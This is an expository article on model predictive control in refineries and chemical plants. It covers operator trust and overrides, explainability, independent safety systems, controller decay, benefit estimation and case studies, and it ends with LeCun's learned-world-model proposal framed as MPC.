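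The MIT slides show a compromise in which engineers set hard limits and operators set their own. If the operators' limits must stay inside the engineers' limits, operators cannot widen the range too far. This does not prevent clamping, because clamping narrows the range.

The size of the controller also affects how operators use their authority. Boder finds that operators tend to switch off the entire controller when something goes wrong instead of isolating the faulty part. Forbes and colleagues note that if engineers divide one large controller into several small ones, operators can turn off one and leave most CVs under control. A single large controller can optimize the whole process, but its behavior is harder to understand. When an operator drops a variable, the controller optimizes again with the remaining variables, and some MVs may move unexpectedly.

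### Why correct moves can look wrong

This can happen with only two MVs, as in a paper machine example from Forbes and colleagues. Steam in one dryer section controls the paper's moisture at the size press, partway along the machine. Steam in the next section controls the moisture at the reel, where the machine winds up the finished paper. A disturbance then makes the paper too wet at both places, and the second section's steam reaches its upper limit.

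To put numbers on it, suppose the paper is 1 percentage point too wet at the size press and 2 points too wet at the reel. Steam in the first section dries the paper equally at both places, and the second section can remove only another 0.4 points at the reel. Two separate loops would remove 1 point with the first section, which puts the size press exactly on target and leaves the reel 0.6 points too wet. An MPC that weights both errors equally chooses the drying *a* in the first section to solve:

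minimize (1 − *a*)² + (1.6 − *a*)²

The answer is *a* = 1.3. The paper is now 0.3 points too dry at the size press and 0.3 points too wet at the reel.

The controller lets the first moisture reading go past its target and stay there because this brings the second one closer to its own target. To an operator used to separate loops, this looks like an overreaction. Forbes and colleagues expect that some operators will see the reason immediately and many won't, and it is much harder to see with dozens of variables.

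Moves can also look wrong because they come early. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse that must stay below 25°C. It is 22°C inside, but the forecast is for strong sunshine that would heat it to 28°C three steps later, so the controller starts cooling now. Someone looking only at the present temperature would see no reason to cool.

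Sometimes the reason for a controller's move lies in another part of the plant. Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, point out that an operator may be in charge of an upstream unit while the MPC adjusts it to control variables downstream. This happened at the Burnaby refinery, where the controller of the catalytic cracker suddenly cut the feed, which it normally keeps at the maximum. Elnawawi and colleagues traced the cut to a column further down the line that removes ethane. The refinery was processing a lighter crude oil, and ethane had probably built up in the column. For several hours the controller added steam to boil it off. The extra vapor raised the pressure drop across the column until the controller could keep it within limits only by cutting the feed.

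In a second incident at the same unit, the controller repeatedly lowered the temperature of the reaction pipe. The pressure difference across one valve has to stay above a minimum, or oil could flow backward into the hot regenerator and explode. The MV that normally maintains this difference had reached its limit, so the controller had to use either the temperature or the feed rate. Lowering the temperature cost less at the prices set in the target optimizer.

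A controller's strange moves are sometimes wrong. Ranjan and Kaisare note in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* that a controller's actions can be completely inappropriate during failures and large disturbances, and that plants occasionally run in conditions the controller's designers did not consider. The operator then has to override the controller, often with little time to work out whether a strange move is right or wrong.

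### Too little trust and too much

Forbes and colleagues warn that some operators who don't understand a controller turn it off whenever it does something they can't explain, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others hand over all responsibility to it and then blame it for every problem in the plant.

Researchers from ABB saw a milder version of the first outcome at an oil rig, three gas plants and a refinery in Norway and India. Two or three of them spent three or four days in each control room. In *Understanding your user* (2013), Husøy, Enkerud and Graven report several cases in which operators took over from an MPC, steered the process back to a more stable state by hand, and then switched the MPC on again. The operators could have adjusted the controller's parameters instead, but manual control was easier to understand. The article doesn't establish whether the MPC would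 have done worse if left alone.

The reasons Boder gives for operators switching off the controller are often mundane. An operator may have missed the training while on leave, or may normally work outside and be covering for someone at the console. The controller may lack a limit that the operators consider important. Some operators prefer to run the unit themselves, as some drivers dislike cruise control.

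Relying too much on the controller causes trouble when it stops. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators quickly lose their sense of how far to move the manipulated variables by hand. Krebsbach and Musliner observed that operators typically turn advanced control off in an abnormal situation, which is also when the plant is hardest to run. The controller has been holding the plant close to its limits, so the operator has less time to react. Suppose an operator would normally keep the heater's outlet 5 degrees above its minimum, while the MPC keeps it 1 degree above. If a fault makes the temperature fall by half a degree a minute, it reaches the minimum in 10 minutes from the operator's usual setting but in 2 minutes from the MPC's.

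The evidence for this comes mostly from experienced practitioners and short visits. Krebsbach and Musliner, who spent a little over a week observing more than five refineries, call their evidence anecdotal. Musliner also worked for Honeywell, which was developing a system to help operators in such situations. Nobody in this literature counts how often operators switch off a controller that is right, compared with how often they leave on one that is wrong.

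Most of the advice is about preparing operators. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing them the controller's predicted path for the plant, marking the limits that keep a CV off target, and discussing examples like the paper machine. Boder recommends asking several operators during the design how they run the unit by hand and which limits they watch. For training, he recommends sessions at the console for every shift, plus a day in a classroom with a simulator. The Norwegian oil company Statoil (2012) listed operator training among the steps of its MPC projects. It switched its controllers on step by step, testing different combinations of limits, and aimed to have them in service at least 99% of the time.

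Showing predictions can also lower trust. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) mentions a study in which operators who could see a model's predictions about batteries often noticed that the predictions did not match the actual batteries, and trusted the model less as a result. This may be a good outcome if the model is unreliable. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) also suggests that trust depends on whether a system's output is correct. In its experiment with planning software, people's trust in a conventional planner rose from 5.68 to 6.27 on a seven-point scale as they used it, while adding explanations to a language model's plans made no significant difference.

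Developers of newer systems face the same problem. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) warns that building managers, who are legally responsible for safety and comfort, will disable an AI system they don't trust. It recommends manual overrides and clearly communicated safety bounds.

### Redesigned displays

The best-known attempt to make MPC easier to supervise began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people have to notice, remember and decide to do a job. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, found that existing screens, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, gave operators poor support for monitoring, diagnosing or adjusting the controller. The MIT slides show part of their replacement. A small graphic for each variable shows its current value, the operator's limits and the engineers' limits. Other marks show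 whether the optimizer is pushing the variable up or down and whether a valve is fully open or closed. An overview page shows alerts and trends.

Guerlain and colleagues argue that a good interface can improve understanding of the automation, but their abstract describes a design case study and reports no measurements of operators' performance. Elnawawi and colleagues later heard from people in the industry that plants had not adopted the product as widely as expected.

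The Burnaby tools are mainly for finding out why a controller has performed badly. The cracker's controller has 44 inputs and 64 CVs, each with a measured value, a target and two limits, so an engineer might have to check more than 400 curves. Elnawawi and colleagues replaced them with one colored map. Each row is a variable, each column is a moment, and the color shows whether the variable was free, at its upper or lower limit, out of service, or given up because the limits conflicted.

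For the feed cut, the engineers had 32 hours of data. They removed every variable whose color did not change around the time of the cut, which left about 30. They then grouped the variables that changed together and used the gain matrix to look up how these affected one another, which led them to the ethane column. The method needs someone who knows the process, and it could miss a cause that lies in another controller's part of the plant.

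Elnawawi and colleagues say the search took a few minutes, but they did not time engineers with and without the map. They got informal feedback on the tools from plant engineers and left a formal usability study for later work. The tools have at least worked on real data from the two incidents.

In the Vargas study, 48 experienced control room operators tried three designs for a plant overview screen in sessions of about two hours. They had to notice problems in the plant while handling a second task, and the study measured their accuracy, workload and awareness of the plant's condition. The study did not involve MPC, and no comparable test of an MPC display seems to be public.

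Two groups have built equipment for studying how operators work with MPC. *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators* (Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated chemical process and its MPC connected to a mock control room. Ranjan and Kaisare, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, simulated two reactors and a separator with 9 measurements and 9 valves. Their MPC sets target temperatures for the PID loops, and they can introduce faults in either the process or its controls. The software records every keystroke and mouse movement, and can work with eye trackers and brain-wave sensors. In their summary, they promise observations of how different people interacted with the controller, but give no results on whether any display or training helped.

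### Explaining individual moves

Other researchers at the same institute have tried to explain a controller's individual moves. Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, trained a neural network to imitate an MPC that cools a simulated reactor. They used SHAP, a standard method that estimates how much each input contributed to a network's output. When the concentration of the feed changed, SHAP attributed most of the controller's response to that concentration and none to the feed's temperature, which had stayed the same.

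This is correct, but an operator could probably have worked it out for a controller with one MV. Pathak and colleagues did not test the explanations on operators. The method also explains the imitation rather than the controller, and the two may differ. In *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches* (2024), Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan acknowledge that this can lose critical information and propose applying the method directly to the MPC, first on a simple reactor and then on a larger simulated plant.

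Naagarajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to methods like SHAP, which relate a move to the current inputs, while an MPC often moves because of a limit it would otherwise cross later. Their own method uses the shadow prices of the limits in the optimization problem to find which ones are affecting the plan, then checks what the model predicts without the move. In the greenhouse, the model predicts that the temperature would cross 25°C without cooling, so the explanation is that cooling prevents this. A language model turns the result into a sentence but has no part in finding the cause.

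They tested the method on data from a greenhouse, a building and a chemical process. Its explanations for the greenhouse scored 0.478, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with explanations written by people. LIME, a method similar to SHAP, scored 0.311. Two or three days of adjustment for a particular plant raised the method's score to about 0.88. Experts rated the explanations an average of 3.43 out of 5 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy and 3.21 for trust. The experiment did not test whether operators made better decisions with the explanations.

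Such an explanation can also describe the controller's reasoning accurately but be wrong about the plant. If the greenhouse model overstates the effect of sunshine, the check without cooling has the same error because it uses the same model, and the operator gets a convincing reason for unnecessary cooling.

### Protections outside the optimizer

Plants therefore have protections that work even if the model is wrong and the operator has noticed nothing. The simplest is a check on the setpoints that the MPC sends. The heater's fuel-flow loop might accept only values between 4 and 10 units and change by at most 0.5 units a minute. If a software fault produced a setpoint of 40, the fuel flow would rise slowly to 10 and stop there. Engineers have to add such checks deliberately. Without them, Krebsbach and Musliner write, a valve starts to open as soon as an operator types 99 instead of 9, and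 hundreds of pounds of extra material may flow through even if the operator corrects the mistake immediately.

A watchdog detects a controller that has stopped. The MPC software changes a number at every interval, and the regulatory control system checks that the number keeps changing. If the number stays the same for, say, three minutes, the regulatory control system disconnects the MPC and returns the loops to the operator. A watchdog cannot detect bad decisions, because a controller with a badly wrong model still updates the number on time.

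The controller can also shut itself off when it loses a critical measurement. On the MIT screen, engineers can mark a CV as critical and enter how many bad readings to allow, which is 5 in the example. With one reading a minute, the controller would run on predictions alone for about five minutes before shutting off. If the CV isn't critical, the controller can drop it and continue. This protects only against readings that the system recognizes as bad, so it would miss a thermometer stuck at a plausible 351 degrees.

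Someone also has to decide what the plant should do once the controller is off. Holding every output where it is can be dangerous if the plant is in the middle of a change. *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) describes an accident at a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The computer was programmed to sound an alarm and freeze its outputs if it detected any fault. One day, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It froze the water at a low flow, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. Every component had worked as specified. The controller was not an MPC, but an MPC that hands over frozen setpoints in the middle of a large move could cause the same kind of accident.

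The last automatic protection is a separate system called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it acts only when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. If the MPC has a limit of 600 degrees for the heater's tubes, the safety system might cut off the fuel at a measured 630, whatever the MPC predicts. This shutdown, called a trip, stops production, so plant owners want the controller and the operator to make it rare.

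The international standard for such systems in the process industries is IEC 61511. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), sets requirements for specifying, designing, installing, operating and maintaining them, so that a plant can rely on them to reach or keep a safe state. The standard grades each safety function by how reliable it must be. At the lowest grade, safety integrity level 1, the function may fail at most one in ten times the plant needs it. According to Control Global, the ordinary control system, which would include the MPC, may provide some protection but may not carry out a safety function of level 1 or higher.

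The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, lists the standard's reasons for normally keeping the two systems apart. Separation makes it less likely that one fault will disable both, and it makes the safety system easier to validate and to protect from intruders. It also leaves engineers free to change the control system, which matters a great deal for MPC because its limits, weights and models change often. If the safety functions ran in the same software, each change could require a new safety assessment.

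Separate equipment can still fail for a shared reason. If six safety devices each failed independently 10% of the time, all six would fail together only one time in a million. At the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the gas scrubber, the flare, the water sprays, the refrigeration, the alarms and the monitoring instruments all failed to work on the night of the 1984 disaster. Leveson and Stephanopoulos attribute this to financial and other pressures, which had led the plant to cut maintenance, hire less qualified staff and turn off the refrigeration to save money. An audit two years earlier had found many of these problems, and nobody had fixed them.

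Operators can also override a working safety system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The automatic systems responded correctly, according to the MIT slides. But no instrument showed the water level in the reactor, and the operators believed it was too high, so they overrode the emergency pump.

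## Keeping the controller working, and how it fails

An MPC controller can lose most of its value without an accident or breakdown. As the plant changes and the model stays the same, operators narrow the limits to cope, until the controller has little left to do. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in Japan in which 33% of MPC users called responding to deteriorating performance a major problem. That figure does not measure how many controllers had deteriorated.

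### Why performance decays

A model fitted at one feed rate can be wrong at another. If the refinery halves the flow of oil through the heater, each unit of fuel heats half as much oil, so it raises the outlet temperature by about 10 degrees instead of the 5 in the model. To raise the temperature by 10 degrees, the controller adds 2 units of fuel and gets a rise of 20. It then removes the 2 units, and the temperature falls back to where it started. Move suppression would damp these swings, but the oil also spends twice as long in the tubes, so the model's timing is wrong too. Boder gives a changed feed rate as an example of how an initially correct model can become too poor to satisfy the operators.

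Equipment changes more slowly, as deposits build up in heat exchangers, valves wear and catalysts lose activity. In Control Global's *The Route to Model Predictive Control Success*, a practitioner explains that his team uses a model from about the middle of the catalyst's life. The model fits less well when the catalyst is very fresh or nearly spent, but those periods are short.

Feedback can hide early decay, because the bias correction makes up for a modest error in the heater's gain and the operator may notice nothing. Feedback protects the target optimizer less, because a wrong gain can make the wrong set of limits look most profitable.

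The regulatory loops under the controller also decay, and one technician may look after several hundred of them. In *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006), David Shook cites studies in which 40% to 80% of a plant's regulatory controls could be significantly improved. Shook worked for Matrikon, which sold software for monitoring controllers.

Sometimes the plant stays the same but its purpose changes. Shook's example is a plant that could once sell everything it made and now runs at a lower rate to cut costs. At the heater, the fuel would no longer be at its maximum, and other variables would reach their limits instead. The controller would then depend on parts of the gain matrix that engineers may never have tested together, and on weights they chose for full production.

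Forbes and colleagues report that the engineers who commission a controller are often unavailable to service it, and that few people know both the process and the control theory well enough to replace them.

### How long controllers last

Most estimates of the rate of decay come from companies that sell the remedy. Shook writes that applications commonly deliver only half their original value within 3 years, and that within 5 years a plant often starts a project much like the first. Honeywell's *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019) cites a survey of users in which benefits fell by an average of 30% to 50% within 3 years. According to the thesis *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, the reported life of such projects is typically 18 to 48 months, while the process units last 20 to 30 years.

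Shook also says that 25% of applications fail within months, 40% fail within about 3 years, 25% continue with reduced benefits, and only 10%, those with adequate support and online monitoring, deliver increased benefits. He gives no source for these shares, and they are hard to reconcile with two other figures in his article. A Shell survey found that advanced controllers were running 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants found 77%. If 65% of all controllers failed within 3 years, these averages would probably be lower, unless plants revived many of the failed controllers or the surveys left out abandoned ones. Shook may also have counted some controllers as failed that were still running but achieving little.

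At least one controller lasted much longer. *7 Years After*, by Biondo, Bonavita and Nicastro, describes an MPC at the Gela refinery in Sicily, on a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The coke collects in one of two drums, and every day or so the operators switch to the other, which disturbs the distillation column. The controller started in 1997 and ran about 94% of the time in its first six months. Later it ran almost 100% of the time that both sections of the furnace were working. In seven years the supplier had to maintain it once, to recalibrate a neural network that estimated the quality of a product.

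Operators at Gela restarted the controller themselves after every shutdown. Biondo and two colleagues think that training and manuals in Italian helped. One of the three worked for ABB, which supplied the controller, and the other two worked for the refinery, so they had good reason to write about a success. The case is still a useful exception, particularly since the unit's throughput had risen from 3,000 to 3,500 tons a day. But the detailed measurements of the controller's benefits date from 1998, so they don't show how much the refinery was still earning from it in 2004, when it was still on.

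### What engineers monitor

A controller's service factor is the share of time it is on. Plants most often use this measure, along with complaints from operators, to decide whether a controller needs attention. A low service factor is a clear sign of trouble, but a controller can have a high one while doing very little. Suppose operators have narrowed the heater's fuel limits to between 7.9 and 8.1 units. The controller can then change the outlet temperature only within a 1-degree range, but its service factor is still 100% if it stays on.

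Engineers therefore also look at how often variables are at their limits. This is hard to interpret because a plant at its economic optimum has many variables at limits. Elnawawi and colleagues describe two charts that Kozub proposed in 2002. One shows the share of time that each MV was free to move and each CV was at a limit. The other counts the free MVs and the CVs at limits from moment to moment. The two counts should normally match, because the optimizer uses each free MV to hold one CV at a limit. If a controller has 14 free MVs on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, it has lost the use of five, and an engineer can look for clamped limits or valves at the end of their travel. Critics point out that such counts do not show how close the other variables are to their limits.

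Software checks the model by comparing its predictions with what the plant did. A large error can come from a wrong model or an unmeasured disturbance. Errors that occur mainly when a particular input changes are stronger evidence that the model is wrong. If the prediction for the heater's outlet is poor whenever the feed rate changes, and good otherwise, the engineer should suspect the model of the feed rate's effect.

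Few plants measure continuously what they most want to know, which is how much money the controller makes. Forbes and colleagues find a clear need for profit-and-loss meters but comparatively little interest in them. They also know of no standard way to monitor an MPC, and two Saudi Aramco engineers, Al-Hamadah and Patwardhan, in *Advanced Process Controls Across the Hydrocarbon Value Chain*, call universal standards for economic benchmarking "virtually nonexistent." Aramco has over 100 controllers at 20 sites, and it divides the work of monitoring them roughly as follows:

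| Who | What they check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Use of the controllers and their financial effect | Every three to six months |
| Central engineers | Models, quality estimates and economic performance | Every one to three months |
| Engineers on site | Service factors, variables at limits and regulatory loops | Every day to every week |

A small central group handles the first two levels. The company's engineers report that sites where operators attend basic MPC training and talk regularly with the engineers make clearly better use of their controllers. This is their impression from experience, and those sites may also be better run in other ways.

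### Repairing the model

Engineers can correct a small error by changing a gain while the controller runs, but for a large one they usually repeat the plant test with automated software. Forbes and colleagues describe one such test at an Aramco refinery, on a catalytic reformer, which makes high-octane gasoline. The controller stayed on while the software moved seven MVs at once in small steps. The test took about 4 days, much less time than the original test, and the engineers began fitting models after the first day. The software ranked each new model from 1 (best) to 5, based on how uncertain its numbers were and how well it predicted.

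Most packages can load new models into a running controller automatically, so a plant could in principle update its controller without an engineer. Forbes and colleagues prefer to keep an engineer involved because the automatic estimates of delays are not always right, especially when the controller was on during the test, and someone still has to choose which stretches of data to use. They also want the engineer to find out what changed in the plant before accepting a new model. If the heater's gain appears to have fallen by a fifth, the tubes may be fouled, or the fuel meter may be reading high. A new model would be the right response to fouled tubes, but it would hide a faulty meter. Most chemical plants change slowly enough to allow time for this check.

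### How much a controller earns

Engineers usually estimate a controller's benefits before it is built. They record an important controlled variable for a while under the existing controls and calculate its mean and standard deviation. Then they assume that the new controller will reduce the standard deviation, calculate how much closer to the limit the mean could move, and use a model of the plant and current prices to convert that shift into money.

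If the plant is to cross the limit as often as before, the calculation is:

shift in the mean = (1 − new deviation ÷ old deviation) × (limit − old mean)

Suppose the heater's outlet temperature averages 355 degrees, with a lower limit of 350 and a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees. If the controller halves the standard deviation, the average can move by 0.5 × (350 − 355) = −2.5 degrees, to 352.5.

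The formula assumes that the variation follows a normal distribution, that the recorded period is typical, that nobody changed the setpoint during it, and that the plant would profit from running closer to this limit. The largest assumption is how much advanced control will reduce the variation. Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, report that planners typically expect it to halve either the standard deviation or its square, the variance, and that some have claimed reductions in the standard deviation of up to 90%.

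Muske and Finegan checked three such methods against a real column that separates ethanol from water. The product had to contain at least 74% ethanol by weight, and running close to that minimum let the column recover more ethanol. At first, people adjusted the product flow by hand. After Muske and Finegan improved the controls, the standard deviation fell from 2.495 to 0.263.

| | Mean ethanol content (%) |
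|---|---|
| Measured before | 79.82 |
| Measured after | 74.54 |
| Predicted if the product misses the limit as often as before | 74.62 |
| Predicted if it misses the limit 5% of the time | 74.43 |
| Predicted with a substitute limit that the old data missed 5% of the time | 76.15 |

The first two predictions are very close, but Muske and Finegan calculated them using the new standard deviation, which they measured after the change. A planner would have had to guess it. With the usual guess that the deviation would halve, the first method predicts a mean of 76.91, a little over half of the improvement the column achieved. The experiment was also short, with four hours of data from before the change and an hour and a half from after.

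Muske and Finegan advise against the third method because it replaces the plant's real limit with an arbitrary one, but vendors have used it. A worked example in Dolenc's *Estimating Benefits From Process Automation* uses this method to raise a temperature from 342.5°F to 345.6°F, which requires the standard deviation to fall by about two-thirds, from 2.8 degrees to 0.9.

The ethanol column raises a more serious doubt about what such estimates measure. Its new controls were ordinary feedback loops, not MPC, yet they reduced the variation by 89%. An MPC project also begins by retuning loops and fixing valves, so the improvement measured before and after the project includes the effect of these repairs. At Gela, Biondo and colleagues compared the first half of 1996 with the first half of 1998. The standard deviation of a quality measure for light gas oil fell from 11.22 to 4.27, and they calculated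 that the project paid for itself in about six months. But the project had also introduced neural networks that estimated product quality between the daily laboratory tests. Their figures are also not entirely consistent, since they put the reduction in variance at around 40%, but the two standard deviations imply 86%.

Bauer and Craig surveyed the methods of economic assessment in 2008 and used the results to propose a formal procedure (Wei and Craig, *Economic performance assessment of two ROM ore milling circuit controllers*). According to Forbes and colleagues, the survey found that industry's assessments lacked a theoretical basis and relied heavily on oversimplified assumptions. *Analysis of Advanced Process Control Technology and Economic Assessment Improvement* (Asawachatroj and Banjerdpongchai, 2012) draws on the survey to recommend that assessments include the value a plant loses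 as its model decays, the benefit of longer equipment life, and a way to estimate the starting point when the old data are missing or wrong. It also recommends that assessments estimate how the plant would perform today without the controller.

This last item matters most for an older controller. Suppose the heater's outlet averaged 355 degrees before the MPC and averages 351 now, but the refinery has since replaced a sticking fuel valve, which alone would have allowed 353. The controller then accounts for 2 of the 4 degrees. Comparing periods when the controller is on with periods when it is off overstates its benefit, because operators tend to switch it off when the plant is in trouble. Switching it on and off at times chosen in advance would be fairer, although the plant would lose money during the off periods if the controller works.

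Many companies have not studied the benefits of control closely. In *Experiences from an industry-university study on control benefits*, Marlin, Brisk and colleagues (2000) found that plants seldom used the available methods for benefit studies, because engineers lacked training and wrongly believed that a study would add much to a project's cost. Hawkins and Hackney recall in *Advanced Process Control* that companies often skipped the formal analysis because they took the benefits for granted. In Control Global's *What is taking so long?*, a manager at the automation company Invensys and an industry analyst agree that suppliers had bypassed their customers' finance departments and invented their own accounting, which led to "all sorts of unsubstantiated ROI numbers."

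MPC probably pays for itself on the units that suit it, because the reported gains are large enough to be worthwhile even if they are overstated. The thesis on maintenance projects gives typical capacity increases of 3% to 5% and payback periods of two months to a year, based on published surveys and interviews with experts. If a controller earned only a quarter of what its supporters claimed, a payback period of six months would become two years. A controller that lasted seven years, as Gela's did, would still be a reasonable investment, but one that failed after 18 months would fail before paying for itself. It remains unclear how much a typical controller earns over its life.

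### Cases from operating plants

Boder's clamped optimizer, mentioned earlier, ran a large part of a refinery by coordinating separate controllers for a catalytic cracker's reactor and regenerator and for several distillation columns. By the time the refinery called him in, the optimizer had been off for quite a while. He found that operators had gradually narrowed the limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures, and on many controlled variables, until nearly every controller was stuck at its limits and the optimizer had no freedom left.

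No single change of this kind looks like a failure, but if operators clamp one of 20 MVs each month and nobody restores it, after a year the controller can no longer move 12 of them freely. Boder calls clamping the most common problem he has seen with such controllers, in petrochemical plants as well as refineries. He recommends training and discipline to prevent it, but does not report how this refinery fixed the problem.

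Operators often have a good reason to tighten a limit, such as a faulty instrument or a disturbance that calls for more caution in one part of the plant. Elnawawi and colleagues note that conditions can take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten the limit. While the limit stays tight, the controller has one less free variable and may make a more costly adjustment, such as cutting the feed.

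Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, looked for forgotten limits in 48 hours of data from a catalytic cracker's main distillation column. The controller had 19 CVs and 10 MVs, each with an upper and a lower limit. The researchers compared the limits that operators had set with those in the controller's documentation. At one point in the data, seven limits were holding the plant back, and three of these were tighter than documented:

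| Variable | Upper limit set by operators | Documented upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| CV 20 | 368 | 369 |
| CV 8 | 316 | 326 |
| CV 1 | 191.5 | 195 |

Vargan and colleagues found the three limits with a copy of the controller's steady-state optimization, which gives the shadow price of each limit. As a check, they solved the problem again with each limit restored, and both methods ranked the three limits in the same order. The operators had tightened the limit on CV 20 for 12 hours and then restored it. Vargan and colleagues recommended a closer look at the other two.

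The refinery now uses the software, which processes an hour of data in a few seconds. Its ranking is easier to trust than its estimate of the losses. CV 20 and CV 8 have the same shadow price, 9,999, which suggests that the number reflects the penalty for crossing a soft limit more than a real loss of profit. An engineer also has to ask the operators whether they still had a good reason for a tight limit, because the software cannot determine that.

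Oil & Gas Journal's *Ethylene plant uses best practices to improve controller performance* (2006) describes an MPC at Nova Chemicals' ethylene plant in Alberta whose problems came from below it in the control hierarchy. The MPC ran all day on only two days of a month and for about a third of the day on five others, probably while the engineers were at work. When it ran, it was about half as fast as its designers had intended. Its predictions were poor for a few variables, so an engineer might well have ordered a new plant test.

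Most of the models were excellent, but the monitoring software found that nearly all the regulatory loops under the controller were performing badly. The loop for the column's feed flow took 7 minutes to recover from a disturbance instead of the intended 1.5, mainly because its valve was sticking. The signal to the valve had to change by 0.31% before the valve moved, and this small amount of sticking caused almost 30% of the loop's control error. The article recommends fitting a positioner, a device that measures the valve's actual position and corrects it, and checking the models for one of the MVs. It does not report whether this solved the problem, and its main purpose was to present the software.

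In both incidents at the Burnaby refinery described earlier, the sudden feed cut and the repeated drops in the reaction pipe's temperature, the controller did what its model, limits and prices required. Both could easily have been mistaken for controller failures. Plant engineers attributed the second, which lasted about 14 hours, to an upset in the unit. Retuning the controller would have been a mistake, although the refinery might have wanted to change the prices that made a lower temperature the cheapest remedy. Elnawawi and colleagues do not report whether the refinery changed anything.

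### Which failures become public

Elnawawi and colleagues found more than 20,000 journal articles on MPC from four decades, most of them about successful applications or control theory. Articles on the everyday problems of plant engineers and operators were rare. The few reported cases mostly come from people with their own services or software to demonstrate. Boder runs a control consultancy, the Nova article presents a monitoring product, and the engineers at Burnaby and the researchers who studied forgotten limits were each testing their own software.

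This affects which failures we hear about. A forgotten limit is a good example for illustrating software that finds such limits, and publishing it causes little embarrassment. A refinery has little to gain from publishing how a wrong model nearly damaged a heater, and its lawyers may object. The published cases are therefore mostly about lost profit, and we cannot use them to estimate how often MPC has put people or equipment at risk.

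The failure rate also can't be calculated from the published cases. Ten published cases would mean 100 failures if plants published one failure in ten, and 10,000 if they published one in a thousand. Either number is possible with thousands of controllers in service for decades, so the small number of public cases is only weak evidence that failures are rare. Some vendors also have an interest in making failure sound common. Desborough and Miller, who wrote in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* that installed controllers, including MPC, "in many cases operate very poorly", worked for Honeywell, which sells monitoring.

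Companies that monitor many controllers could publish better evidence, such as how often each was off, why, and what it cost to fix. Aramco's engineers have published one example of their benchmarking, a chart comparing three unnamed plants on two unnamed indicators.

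## Planning with a learned world model

Most industrial MPC controllers use linear models, but engineers were already running MPC with neural networks in the 1990s. In *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, Piche, Keeler and four colleagues reported more than 50 industrial applications by 1999, in refining, chemicals, paper and food. All six worked for Pavilion Technologies, which sold the software.

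A linear model is usually good enough for a plant that stays near one operating point, but a plastics reactor switches to a different grade of product every few days. At Chevron's polyethylene reactor in Cedar Bayou, Texas, some gains varied by a factor of ten or more over the operating range. Few plant operators would accept a test at every grade, so Pavilion trained a neural network on two years of ordinary operating records, which covered every product the reactor made. The network predicts only where each CV will settle, and a simple linear model adds the timing. Engineers normally fit the linear model to a plant test at a single operating point, but for this reactor they did it without a test.

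When the target changes, the controller calculates the gain at the current steady state and at the new one. If the gain is 5 now and will be 3 at the end, the controller uses about 4 halfway there. At Cedar Bayou, where the controller had been running for two years, the variance of the main quality measure fell by half, cutting its standard deviation by about 29%. Grade changes, which had taken several hours and produced off-grade plastic, took half as long.

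### Two guards against a bad network

Pavilion's product, Process Perfecter, let engineers put bounds on the network's gains. More fuel always warms the oil in a heater, so an engineer can rule out a negative gain even if one fits the data better. Bounds also help feedback work. With one MV and one CV, bias corrections converge if the true gain is less than twice the model's, so if the heater's true gain never exceeds 8, keeping the network's gain above 4 is enough. Piche and colleagues add that bounds helped engineers who were used to linear models by letting them decide how much nonlinearity to allow.

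Qin and Badgwell explain that the output of a typical network of that period goes flat outside its training data, so its gains fall toward zero. If the heater's modeled gain dropped to 0.1, the controller would calculate that it needed 100 units of fuel to raise the oil by 10 degrees. Aspen Technology's product Aspen Target guarded against this. Its model was the sum of a linear part and a network, and the software calculated a confidence index as it ran. When the index was low, the software gradually turned off the network and relied on the linear part.

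Engineers can set bounds on gains only if they know what the variables mean. For example, they can limit the effect of fuel on temperature because people measure and understand both. A confidence index does not require this knowledge, because it only has to detect that the network is working outside its training data.

### LeCun's proposal

In a position paper, LeCun (2022), then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building autonomous machines around a learned world model, a neural network trained to predict the results of actions. The machine would choose its actions at run time by searching for a sequence with a low predicted cost. He acknowledged that this is essentially MPC with a receding horizon, except that the machine learns the model and part of the cost function.

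The slides of a talk by LeCun (2023) list six modules, most of which have a counterpart in a refinery:

| Module | What it does | Refinery counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world | Sensors and state estimation |
| World model | Predicts future states | Plant model |
| Cost | Computes "discomfort" | Objective function |
| Actor | Finds the best sequence of actions | Solver |
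| Short-term memory | Stores past states and their costs | Plant records |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for a task | Engineers and operators |

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that every module is assumed to be differentiable. A computer can then calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, and adjust the action accordingly. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* notes that every module is a trained network except the actor and the intrinsic cost, which is the part of the cost that the designers fix. A trained critic estimates costs further in the future.

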